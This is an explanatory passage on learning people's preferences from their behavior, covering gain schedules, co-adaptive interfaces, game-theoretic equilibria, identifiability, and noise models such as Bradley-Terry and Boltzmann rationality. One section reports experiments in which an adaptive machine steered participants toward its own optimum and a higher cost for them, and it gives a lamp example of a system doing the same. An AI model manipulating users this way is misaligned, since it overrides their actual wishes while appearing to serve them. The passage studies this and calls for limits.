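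People who are still learning a task create a similar problem. In *Conventional analysis of trial-by-trial adaptation is biased*, Blustein, Shehata and colleagues (2018) had 12 people each make 70 attempts to hit a target with a computer mouse that was less sensitive than they expected. For all 12, a standard measure of how much people correct their errors was lower over the first 30 attempts than over the last 30. Early on, people kept missing in the same direction because they hadn't yet learned how the mouse behaved, and a system could easily mistake this for drift. Blustein and colleagues recommend using only the attempts after performance has stabilized. To find them, they start with the last ten attempts, add earlier ones one at a time, and stop where the average error is known most precisely.

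The value of q can also change over time. *Modeling inter-trial variability of pointing movements during visuomotor adaptation* found that people's planning noise changed while they adapted to a distorted display. A person's taste may likewise be stable for years and then change within weeks.

### Schedules for the gain

In *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020) describe a device that lets users move a cursor with their arms. A computer converts eight signals from arm sensors into the cursor's two coordinates and adapts the conversion to the way each user moves. If the gain for the k-th observation is 1/k, the gain shrinks and the system eventually stops responding to new data, although users' movements keep changing as they practice. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi therefore chose a fixed gain. They warn that a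 gain above 0.01 may make the conversion unstable, while one too close to zero would miss changes that take less than a few hours.

A gain that suits one device can be useless for another, because its effect depends on how often data arrive. At a gain of 0.01, an observation loses half its weight after 69 more observations. That takes 1.4 seconds for sensors that record 50 times a second, as theirs did, and about eight months for a lamp that someone adjusts twice a week.

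A constant gain that is right in the long run is too low at the start. With a first guess 40 points off and a gain of 0.095, nearly 15 points of that error remain after ten settings. Cutler and colleagues propose starting with a high gain and lowering it in stages, each time to the midpoint between the current gain and the best long-run value. They prove that this brings the error near its floor sooner when drift is slow compared with noise. The full Kalman filter also starts with a high gain and lowers it, but recalculates it after every observation. On the slider, a filter with no prior information about theta uses gains of 1, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26 for the first four settings, almost the same as those of a plain average. By the tenth setting its gain is 0.13, and it then levels off at 0.095 instead of continuing toward zero as the average's would.

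A smooth schedule still responds slowly to a sudden change. If theta jumps from 60 to 35, a system with a gain of 0.095 needs 17 settings, or about two months with the lamp, to come within 5 points of the new value on average. A system with change detection responds faster. It keeps its gain low until it finds enough evidence of a jump, then starts learning afresh.

Suppose that after every four settings the system compares their average with its earlier estimate, and restarts if they differ by more than 15 points. At the first check, it would catch a 25-point jump about 95 percent of the time, but a 10-point jump only 20 percent of the time. It would restart by mistake about once every three years. Lowering the threshold to 10 points would let it catch 50 percent of 10-point jumps at the first check, but about one check in ten would then be a false alarm. The system still has to trade speed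 against noise, though it handles large jumps much better.

Some AI systems that learn users' preferences already allow for change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes agents that keep an explicit memory of preferences and revise outdated entries, such as a user's favorite drink. *PREFER* (2026) tests a system that learns which aspects of a product a user wants review summaries to cover. When the simulated user's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, both versions of the system adapted with a lag. The version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better, possibly because it was less likely to keep returning to the aspects it already favored.

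Whether a system faces a permanent floor depends on how preferences change, and the sources disagree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that human preferences constantly drift. *PEARL* (2026) calls indefinite drift at a constant rate unrealistic, because people go through periods of rapid change and then settle. It tests a method that adjusts how much it forgets based on its prediction errors. In one test, the preferences of 75 percent of the simulated users changed over the first three rounds and then stayed fixed for seven. By the last round, the method scored 3.6 points higher than one that always chose the option that currently looked best.

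The test shows that the method can handle this pattern, but the test's designers chose the pattern, so the result is not evidence that real preferences follow it. If they do, the error can shrink toward zero during each stable period, and the person's variability matters mainly because it determines how much of that period the system spends learning the new preference. For the lamp, reducing the error to 1 point takes about 100 settings, so a preference that lasts less than a year would change before the error fell that far.

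## What changes when the person is adapting too?

So far, each action has served as a separate reading of what the person wants. The readings stop being separate once the system acts on its estimate and the person reacts. Suppose that, after one unaided setting, the system always moves the slider to its current estimate before the person touches it. The person then moves it four-fifths of the way to theta, give or take the usual random error. Each new setting therefore contains a fifth of the error in the estimate it is meant to correct.

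If the system averages these settings, its typical error after 100 of them is 1.3 points instead of 1. If the person is more easily satisfied and stops four-fifths of the way toward the estimate, the typical error is about 6 points, and halving it takes roughly 32 times as many settings. Both errors shrink toward zero as settings accumulate, but agreement between the settings and the estimate is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

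### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

The person's response to the system can also change where their actions settle. Suppose the room has a ceiling light as well as the lamp. The person controls the lamp, h, and likes it at 60. The system controls the ceiling light, m, and aims only to match it to the lamp. The person would like the ceiling light at 90, so their cost is 0.01(h − 60)² + 0.01(m − 90)².

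If the person treats the ceiling light as fixed, their best setting for the lamp is 60. The system matches it, so both lights end up at 60 and the person's cost is 9 units. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of actions where neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own action.

But if the ceiling light follows the lamp immediately, the person may notice that turning up the lamp also brightens the ceiling light. They then do best by setting the lamp to 75, which puts both lights at 75 and halves their cost to 4.5 units. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader chooses its best action knowing how a follower will respond. It is human-led when the person is the leader.

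The person's objective is the same in both cases, but their settings differ by 15 points. A system that used their average setting as its estimate of theta would be correct at the Nash equilibrium and 15 points too high at the Stackelberg equilibrium, however much data it had.

### How speed changes the outcome

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) studied a similar conflict. Participants moved a cursor sideways to keep an on-screen rectangle as small as possible. The rectangle's height showed their cost, which depended on the cursor's position, h, and a machine's hidden action, m. The machine had a different cost, and its best response was to set m equal to h.

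In the first experiment, 20 people each played two 40-second trials at each of seven adaptation rates. The rate was the fraction of the gap between m and h that the machine closed with each update. The scale for both actions ran from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. At a rate of 0, m stayed at −0.2, and at a rate of 1 it copied the cursor. In theory, both actions would be −0.2 in the Nash equilibrium and 0.2 in the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium.

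The median actions moved from the Nash point at slow rates to the Stackelberg point at fast ones. At the slowest rate, people's actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash prediction, and at the fastest rate the reverse was true. Faster adaptation helped the participants, whose cost function gives 0.144 at the Nash point and 0.08 at the Stackelberg point. The machine's cost is 0.02 at both.

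The shift probably occurred because the machine's adaptation rate affected what people could learn by moving the cursor. At a rate of 0.003, the machine took nearly four seconds to close half the gap, assuming it updated 60 times a second, as often as the experimenters recorded data. Someone who nudged the cursor would therefore first see the effect of their own movement alone. At a rate of 1, they would see the combined effect of their movement and the machine's response. Chasnov and colleagues note that the shift would not have occurred if people had followed the slope of their own cost with the machine's action held fixed.

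An observer who didn't know that the machine was responding could badly misread the participants' objective. Their cost function includes the term (2/15)h, which penalizes moving right. Suppose the observer knows every other term, sees people settle at the Stackelberg point and assumes that m is fixed. The coefficient that best explains their behavior is then −2/15, which has the right size but the wrong sign.

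In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same shift when the person, the machine or both controlled two actions. They tested five adaptation rates, with 30 people in each version of the game. When both sides controlled two actions, people settled near the Nash point at a rate of 0.001, near the Stackelberg point at 0.1, and about halfway between the two at 0.01.

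The halfway point happened to be close to the machine's own optimum, so the machine scored best at the middle rate. A designer who tuned the rate only to improve the machine's score would have chosen that rate, even though people did better when the machine was faster. This means a machine can influence people through its speed alone.

Another 30 people played with a display that showed more of their cost. They saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, with lighter dots marking lower-cost positions, instead of a circle whose size gave the current cost. Their actions were generally closer to the Nash point than those of people who saw only the circle. Isa and colleagues suggest that the dots drew them there by showing what each position would cost if the machine held still. This information was accurate at each moment but did not account for the machine's response.

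Another possible explanation is that the machine adapted more slowly with the dots, which would also move play toward the Nash point. The experimenters recorded data 60 times a second with the circle but only 24 times with the dots. If the machine updated at those frequencies, it adapted two and a half times more slowly with the dots at the same nominal rate.

When a system adapts to a fixed or drifting theta, the gain affects how quickly it learns and how much noise it picks up. In these games, the objectives conflicted, so the machine's speed also changed where play settled. If the ceiling-light system had the same objective as the person, both equilibria would put the lamp at 60 and the ceiling light at 90. Isa's algorithm for shared objectives relies on this agreement. The formula for the Kalman gain does not account for a change in behavior that the gain itself causes.

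### Steering people who respond optimally

A machine can also choose a rule for how its action depends on the person's. In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, with 20 new participants, the machine shifted its rule slightly between paired trials to estimate how people responded, then adopted the rule that would be best for it if people kept responding that way. People adapted to the new rule, and the process repeated ten times. Play moved toward a point where each side correctly anticipates the other's response. The person did better as a result and the machine did worse, so modeling people does not always benefit a machine.

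In the third experiment, also with 20 new people, the machine used the rule m = L · h. In each pair of trials, it tried two slightly different values of the slope L, compared its costs, and changed L in the direction that lowered them. Over ten rounds, people's actions moved from the Stackelberg point to the machine's optimum, where both actions are zero. The machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible value.

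The participants were still responding optimally. Near zero, increasing h alone raises their cost by 2/15 per unit, while increasing m lowers it by 22/75 per unit. With a slope of 5/11, m rises by 5/11 for each unit of h, so the two effects cancel and participants can do no better than leave h at zero. Their cost there is 0.096, a fifth higher than at the Stackelberg point where they started, although the machine never estimated their cost function.

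The same method would work on the lights. Suppose an energy-saving system has targets of 40 for the lamp and 50 for the ceiling light. It can set the ceiling light to 50 when the lamp is at 40, and raise it by half a point for each further point the person dims the lamp. The person's best response is to set the lamp to 40, with a loss of 20 units. The record would show a person who reliably chooses 40, although they like the lamp at 60.

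Such steering may be harder outside the laboratory. In the experiments, participants could see their cost continuously, had only one action to choose and could not see what the machine was doing. A person who understood the rule might refuse to cooperate, or might try to steer the machine. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of this in their short experiments. They conclude that algorithms may need limits when a machine's goals differ from people's.

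A device can also be designed to steer its user. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), Sam Burden suggests that a rehabilitation device could elicit muscle activity that people find hard to produce when asked.

### When both sides are learning

In the rectangle game, the machine's way of responding stayed the same throughout a trial, so people could learn it. Learning is harder when the machine's way of responding keeps changing. Madduri and colleagues (2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) studied this problem with a cursor that people control through their muscles. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) describes the experiment in detail.

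Fourteen people each wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and tried to make a cursor follow a moving target. A *decoder*, a set of weights that started out random, converted their muscle signals into cursor movement. About every 18 seconds, the system calculated which weights would have worked best over the previous 20 seconds and moved the decoder part of the way toward them. The adaptation gain, which set how far the decoder moved, was 0.25 in the slow condition and 0.75 in the fast one. Each person completed 16 five-minute trials.

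Tracking improved more with the slow decoder. People's behavior also changed more with it, as measured by how their muscle activity depended on what they saw on the screen. In pilot tests, gains of 0.25 and 0.5 gave similar results, and only 0.75 made the cursor harder to control.

One explanation is that the fast decoder made what people had learned obsolete. At a gain of 0.75, each update replaced three-quarters of the old decoder, so a contraction that had moved the cursor left might soon do something else. At a gain of 0.25, half of the old decoder was replaced in about 43 seconds. But a fast decoder also picks up more noise from each 20-second sample, which could make it worse even for a person who isn't learning. Comparing two gains cannot separate these effects.

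Research on devices controlled by brain signals gives some support to the first explanation. According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts learning, while adapting it occasionally lets people develop skill much as they do with a fixed decoder. The review also notes that models of such systems can become unstable if the person and the decoder learn at poorly matched rates.

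Madduri also varied a penalty on the size of the decoder's weights. A higher penalty made the decoder less sensitive, and people responded with more effort, as measured by how strongly their muscles reacted to the target and cursor. Tracking accuracy did not change significantly. With a more sensitive decoder, some people relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, some kept up their effort and moved it faster, and others did a bit of both. These differences may reflect preferences, but a person's effort alone is poor evidence of how much they dislike effort, because it depends on the decoder's settings.

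De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, simulated a user and an interface that learn at the same time. The interface converts body movements into a few control signals. It has no information about the user's task, so it learns which movements the user makes most and adjusts to transmit as much of them as possible. The simulated user learns to repeat movements that have a visible effect. Each has its own learning rate, but the user's is multiplied by the share of the movement that the interface transmits, so an interface that discards most of the user's movement also slows the user's learning.

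De Santis simulated the user's movements as highly correlated, to resemble recordings from an earlier experiment. Each value was 99 percent of the previous one plus a new component. As a result, 199 readings, or about four seconds of data at 50 readings a second, contain about as much information about the average as one independent reading.

In the simulations, an interface that adapts did better than one where only the user adapts. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under the assumptions of their model, adaptation on both sides cannot outperform the best possible fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user. This doesn't contradict the simulations, because an adaptive interface can be better than an ordinary fixed one without beating the best fixed one. A designer who doesn't yet know the user usually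 can't choose the best fixed decoder in advance.

### What the record reveals about the objective

A system can try to account for the interaction while it estimates the person's objective. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, did this with a robotic wrist exoskeleton. Thirty people wore it while tracking a moving path on a screen. The robot modeled each person as minimizing a weighted sum of tracking error and effort. For each candidate set of weights, it calculated the Nash equilibrium between itself and the person, then chose the weights whose equilibrium best predicted the recent movements and forces. It repeated this as new data arrived.

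The interaction remained stable and reduced people's effort. The robot identified patterns of behavior that differed between people but stayed consistent for each person over time. People also changed their behavior when the experimenters changed how much the robot tried to spare them effort.

Consistency is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimated weights are correct. If someone anticipates the robot's response, as people did in the fast rectangle games, a model that assumes a Nash equilibrium can produce the same wrong estimate every time. As in the circle game, even a correct model can recover only the ratios between the weights, not the overall scale of the costs.

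Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, makes a related criticism of the muscle-cursor study. Madduri and colleagues divided their recordings into windows in which the decoder was fixed. For each window, they fitted a linear rule relating what the person saw to what their muscles did, and treated changes in the rule as adaptation. Waggoner proves that a user whose rule varies can produce exactly the same series of fitted rules as a user whose rule is constant, if the variations cancel out in every fit.

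The proof is narrow because the variations can cancel only if the second user's rule changes within a window, or if the situations in that window are too similar to reveal the difference. If the rule is linear and constant within each window, the situations are varied enough, and there is no noise, the fit recovers the rule exactly. So the theorem leaves open whether the method can detect slower changes from one window to the next.

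Waggoner also warns that a new decoder changes the situations a person encounters, which can change the fitted rule even if the person has not changed. This can happen if the person's real rule isn't linear. For example, someone might ignore small tracking errors and correct only large ones. As the decoder improves and large errors become rarer, the fitted response weakens, so the person seems to be making less effort to correct errors.

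Noise can cause a similar mistake when the system reacts to what the person does. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) explains that feedback makes a system's inputs depend on earlier noise, which biases any estimate that assumes the two are independent. For example, if the ceiling light always copies the lamp, the two brighten and dim together. A system that didn't account for its own rule could conclude that the person adjusts the lamp to match the ceiling light.

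Several objectives may explain how a person responds to the system's current rule, even if that response is known exactly. The table shows where three people would set the lamp under different rules for the ceiling light if each gave the best response without noise.

| What the person wants | Ceiling light fixed | Ceiling light matches the lamp | Ceiling light 10 points above the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
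| Lamp at 60 and ceiling light at 90, equally important | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Lamp at 75, indifferent to the ceiling light | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Lamp at 60 and ceiling light at 80, with the ceiling light three times as important | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |

While the ceiling light matches the lamp, all three people choose 75, so we could not tell their objectives apart even with unlimited data of this kind. This is a failure of *identifiability*. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) notes that this kind of failure depends on the set of possible models and on how the experimenter disturbs the system, whatever the size of the dataset.

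The remedy is to vary the system's behavior. Waggoner suggests adding random changes to the decoder, independent of what the user does, or running longer experiments with fewer resets. In the lights example, holding the ceiling light fixed distinguishes the second person from the other two, and keeping it 10 points above the lamp distinguishes the first from the third.

Noise determines how much data this takes. If settings have a standard deviation of 10 points, five settings with a fixed ceiling light are enough to tell the first person from the second with about 95 percent accuracy. Telling the first from the third takes about 170 settings with the ceiling light 10 points above the lamp, or about 20 months at two settings a week.

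The person also needs time to discover each new rule. If the rule changed every evening, they might never notice that the ceiling light responds to the lamp, and so might treat it as fixed. The first and third people would then set the lamp to 60 under every rule, and an observer would learn nothing from the rule changes about the ceiling light they want.

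## What must a system assume about the noise?

A system that averages a person's brightness settings assumes that the person's errors cancel out, which it cannot confirm from the settings alone. A system that learns from choices between options has to assume more. Someone who picks a brightness of 50 over one of 80 nine times out of ten evidently prefers 50, but to infer how strongly, the system needs a noise model, a formula that relates the strength of a preference to how often people pick the option they like less.

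### From Thurstone to Boltzmann

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option makes a slightly different impression each time, with the variation following a bell curve, and that people pick whichever option impresses them more at that moment. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a more convenient curve. If r is the reward of an option (its cost with the sign reversed), the chance of picking A over B is

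P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))).

Here β is the rationality parameter. When two options differ in reward by 1 unit, the person picks the better one 50 percent of the time if β is 0, 73 percent if β is 1 and over 99 percent if β is 5. The original Bradley-Terry model has no separate β. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that it corresponds to logistic noise with a scale of 1.

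With suitable scaling, the probabilities from Thurstone's bell curve and Bradley and Terry's logistic curve never differ by more than about one percentage point. For rare mistakes, though, the ratio between them can be large. Where the logistic curve predicts one mistake in 1,000 choices, the bell curve predicts about one in 40,000.

Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. This extends it to any number of options:

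P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / (sum of exp(β · r) over all the options).

Researchers call this *Boltzmann rationality* and apply it to single actions and to sequences of actions, known as trajectories. Luce's assumption can fail when options resemble each other. If someone is equally likely to choose a lamp's reading preset or its film preset, the formula implies that adding a second, nearly identical film preset will reduce the reading preset's share from a half to a third. A real person would probably still choose the reading preset about half the time.

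The slider's bell curve is a special case of the Boltzmann model. If the options are all the positions on the scale and the loss at position x is ½k(x − theta)², the Boltzmann formula gives a bell curve centered on theta with a variance of 1/(βk). With a standard deviation of 10 points and a curvature k of 0.02, β is 0.5.

Jeon and colleagues give a reason for choosing this formula. If we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within ε of the best possible reward, the Boltzmann model is the most random pattern of choices that fits, so it adds no further assumptions about how the person errs. A larger ε means a lower β. On the slider, β is 1/(2ε), so the person's average shortfall of 1 unit again gives a β of 0.5.

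They also show how to fit about ten kinds of feedback into the formula. For each kind, the designer specifies which options the person had and what each option would have meant for the robot's behavior. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. If it is switched off, the robot follows its path up to that moment and then stands still. If it is left on, it completes the path. The robot can then treat the button press as a comparison between these two trajectories. Similarly, it can treat an instruction such as "Do not go over the water" as a choice of all the trajectories that comply with it.

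The system usually has to guess which options the person considered. If a child lock stops the slider at 70, someone who wants 90 will choose 70. A system that doesn't know about the lock will conclude that they want 70.

### Strong preference or careful choice?

The formula contains only the product of β and the reward difference. If a person picks A 90 percent of the time, that product is about 2.2, which could mean a difference of 2.2 with a β of 1 or a difference of 1.1 with a β of 2. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), simulated people judge pairs of trajectories, and doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in reward. Their accuracy on a pair they had judged correctly 90 percent of the time then falls to 75 percent.

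More answers of the same kind can't separate the two quantities. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which models a reward as a weighted sum of several qualities, removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to 1. This lets a system compare the qualities, but the total is a convention, so it doesn't measure how much the person cares.

Often this doesn't matter, because θ is the same whatever the scale, but it does matter when a system has to balance one person's wishes against another's. Suppose two people share a lamp. One wants it at 60 and the other at 30, and an error of the same size is equally bad for both, so the best compromise is 45. The first person's settings have a standard deviation of 5 points and the second's 10. A system that assumes the same β for both will infer that the first person cares four times as much and set the lamp to 54, giving that person more influence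 only because their hand is steadier.

### When the noise has the wrong shape

If people's choices follow the assumed model, noise only increases the amount of data needed. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work proving that the standard estimation method recovers the true rewards when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise of this kind reversed 33.6 percent of 300,000 preference labels. Performance still followed the same trend as without noise, though slightly less closely.

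Now suppose that a person answers one question in ten by tossing a coin, perhaps because they are distracted, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. Even if they prefer A enormously, they will pick B in half of the coin tosses, so they agree with their own preference only 95 percent of the time. A system that ignores the coin tosses will read this as a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. (A gap here is β times the reward difference.)

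| True gap | How often the person picks A | Gap the system infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 10 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The system can't correct this by changing β, because the coin tosses shrink its estimates of large gaps much more than its estimates of small ones. Suppose it must choose between a plan that satisfies one preference with a gap of 10 and a plan that satisfies four preferences with a gap of 1 each. The first plan is better, by 10 to 4, but the system estimates 2.94 for the first and 3.54 for the second, so it chooses the second.

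More data narrows the system's estimate around the wrong value. Its 95 percent range for the largest gap runs from about 2.0 to 3.8 after 100 comparisons, and from 2.85 to 3.03 after 10,000. A designer can remove the bias by adding the coin tosses to the model, but strong preferences remain hard to measure. The table's last two rows differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so it takes more than 5,000 answers to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 10.

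Assuming the wrong shape of noise can also shift the apparent optimum. In the earlier example, the person has a theta of 60 and a sense of the best position that varies with a standard deviation of 10, so they pick a slider fixed at 50 over one fixed at 90 in 84 percent of cases. A Boltzmann model with a β of 0.5 predicts 98 percent. A system that uses this model and knows the curvature will estimate theta at 65.8 to match the lower figure, however many times it repeats the question. The estimate is wrong because the model assumes the same noise in every comparison, whereas this person's noise has a larger effect when the options are further apart.

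Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of rewards. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality matters most in each comparison. The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce this cycle at any value of β, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

A wrong assumption about the noise does not always do much damage. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) used three simulated two-dimensional problems to test a method that assumes Bradley-Terry noise of a fixed size. The method still worked fairly well when the type and amount of noise in the data changed. This gives some reassurance about moderate errors in the noise model, but all of the simulated noise was random, and systematic error is harder to handle.

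### Which value of beta?

Many systems set β to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this default on simulated people who moved around a grid of colored squares. The system had to infer each color's value from demonstrations, comparisons or decisions to stop a robot. When the simulated people were very noisy, a system that assumed a β of 1 did much worse than one that first estimated β. The system that estimated β did about as well as one given the true value.

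Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person never errs, the true reward function fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the system assumes. But if they make a mistake, the probability that the system assigns to that choice under the true reward function falls at least exponentially as β rises. Suppose option A is better than option B by 3 units of reward, and the person picks B once. This should happen 18 percent of the time if β is 0.5, but only about once in three million choices if β is 5. At the higher value, a single mistake would make the system nearly rule out the true reward function.

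Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a β that is too low rather than too high. That suits a system that might reject the truth because of one mistake, but not every system. The earlier system that combined one slider setting with information about other people has a mean squared error of 80 with the correct β, 90 when β is four times too high, and 125 when it is four times too low. Overestimating β does less harm here because the system can at worst copy the person's setting, whereas underestimating it may lead the system to largely ignore that setting.

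To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known objective and observed how well they pursued it. This separates reliability from strength of preference because the reward differences are known. However, the designer has to assume people are as careful with an assigned objective as with their own.

Estimating β can help even if the Boltzmann model is wrong. The person who chose between 50 and 90 picks 50 over 72 in 54 percent of cases. If the system uses both questions and fits β as well as theta, it finds a β of 0.19 and puts theta at 59.1, much closer to 60 than before. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helped when simulated people were shortsighted or paid attention mainly to extreme moments. It did not help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, partly because the best β then differed from one objective to another. Even where fitting β helped,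 the system often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

They also ran a small study with seven people, in which slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. In the simulations, demonstrations gave the system more information than comparisons when people were reliable, but less when they were very noisy. A system with the wrong β may therefore request the less informative kind of feedback, as well as misinterpret the feedback it gets.

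More recent work sets β separately for each answer. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate how likely a cognitive bias was to have influenced each choice. They lowered β as that estimate rose, so choices more likely to be biased counted for less. They tested this on questions with a known unbiased answer and a tempting biased one. By default, the simulated people preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with the adjusted values chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained without them. The method depends on the language model detecting the bias, which is easier for textbook fallacies than for matters of taste such as lighting.

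### Tests against real behavior

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Laidlaw and Dragan tested Boltzmann rationality on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The objective was known, so any failure had to come from the model of how people pursue it. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing.

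The Boltzmann model failed because it treats mistakes as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who walks to work by route A for four days, although route B is shorter. If the only known goal is to get to work quickly, the model confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because past choices don't affect its predictions. Players in the game also often repeated the same inefficient move whenever the same situation arose.

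Their alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to *policies*, which are rules for what to do in every situation. It assumes that better policies are more likely but that each person keeps to one, so the model can learn a person's habits as it observes more of their actions. It predicted the players' actions nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of many other games, although it used less than three minutes of play from each player.

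Laidlaw and Dragan argue that we can't use a model to infer the correct objective from behavior if it can't explain behavior when the objective is known. This is too strong as a general rule, because a system with a badly wrong β would predict slider settings poorly but could still find theta by averaging. The argument does apply to consistent mistakes, but knowing that people have habits isn't enough to identify which of their consistent choices are mistakes. The person on route A may take a longer route out of habit, or may like the park along the way. In the game, the researchers could tell habits from goals because they knew the goal.

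Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticize the standard models more broadly. They argue that a model of human feedback should vary with the person and context and change over time. They present this as a research agenda, not a tested alternative.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

One reason behavior changes over time is that people may not yet know what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much the person enjoys the results. What the observer can infer about the person's preferences depends on how the person learns.

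Suppose an observer assumes only that the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that their average shortfall per choice shrinks toward zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the person by always predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person has lost a total of 10 units while learning, an observer who acts on these predictions loses at most 11.

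But the observer can't reliably learn anything about the other options. A person who always chooses the same film might dislike every other film or enjoy them all equally. Both kinds of people are no-regret learners and behave identically, so no method can tell them apart. This is a problem if the favorite film becomes unavailable and the system has to suggest a replacement.

The observer can learn more if the person makes Boltzmann choices based on their current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth. The person then sometimes chooses options that seem worse to them, and how often they choose each one reflects how rewarding they think it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate the rewards, up to a constant added to all of them, from the share of choices each option has received so far. The average error shrinks over time, even though the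 record includes the person's early mistakes. The guarantee is weaker for options that the person rarely chooses.

The same thing happens on the slider. Someone's first ten settings might average 20 points too low because they are still finding out what they like. If their later settings are unbiased, the early mistakes lower the overall average by 2 points after 100 settings and by 0.2 after 1,000.

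The proof requires the observer to know β, since the observer cannot separate β from the reward differences using the shares alone. It also requires the person to keep learning. Neither model of learning describes someone who stops exploring too early, like the four people in the experiment by Chen and colleagues who tried only nearly straight movements.

### Can behavior alone separate goals from errors?

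All these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. The best-known argument that they must is in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The paper describes a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, so even an observer with a perfect record of what the person does, and would do in any situation, could not rule out any reward function.

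The person whose slider settings scatter around 55 might want 55, or might want 60 and misread the scale. They might also want nothing and set the slider to about 55 by reflex, or want to be as far from 55 as possible and consistently choose the settings that serve that goal worst.

This problem is more fundamental than the one with the ceiling light, where three people with different wishes all set the lamp to 75. We could tell them apart by changing the rule for the ceiling light because we had assumed that each of them gave the best response. Without any such assumption, their behavior under a new rule would be just as ambiguous as before.

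Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not work for inferring what a person wants from their behavior. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for a person's behavior, a few more instructions can add that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. A sensible explanation is also about as simple as its opposite, in which the person has the reverse goal and pursues it as badly as possible, because turning one into the other takes only two changes of sign.

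To complete the argument, they have to show that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones. They give three reasons to think so but don't prove it. A sensible explanation has to specify the strength of every bias, people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from biases.

These reasons show that the sensible explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest description of the behavior. Human behavior is also complex, and if people do pursue goals by imperfect planning, the shortest description of what they do might be one of their goals and their planning. A similar argument would cast doubt on physics, where someone could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens.

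Even if the sensible explanation is the simplest, its opposite is almost as simple, so the observer would be choosing between a goal and its reverse based on a difference of a few symbols in length. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so the choice wouldn't matter for prediction. But a system that acts on the person's behalf would do the worst possible thing if it picked the wrong explanation.

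Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. To agree, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which the two call *normative assumptions*. The bias detector that Horter and colleagues use depends on such assumptions, because it is based on a view of which answers are mistakes.

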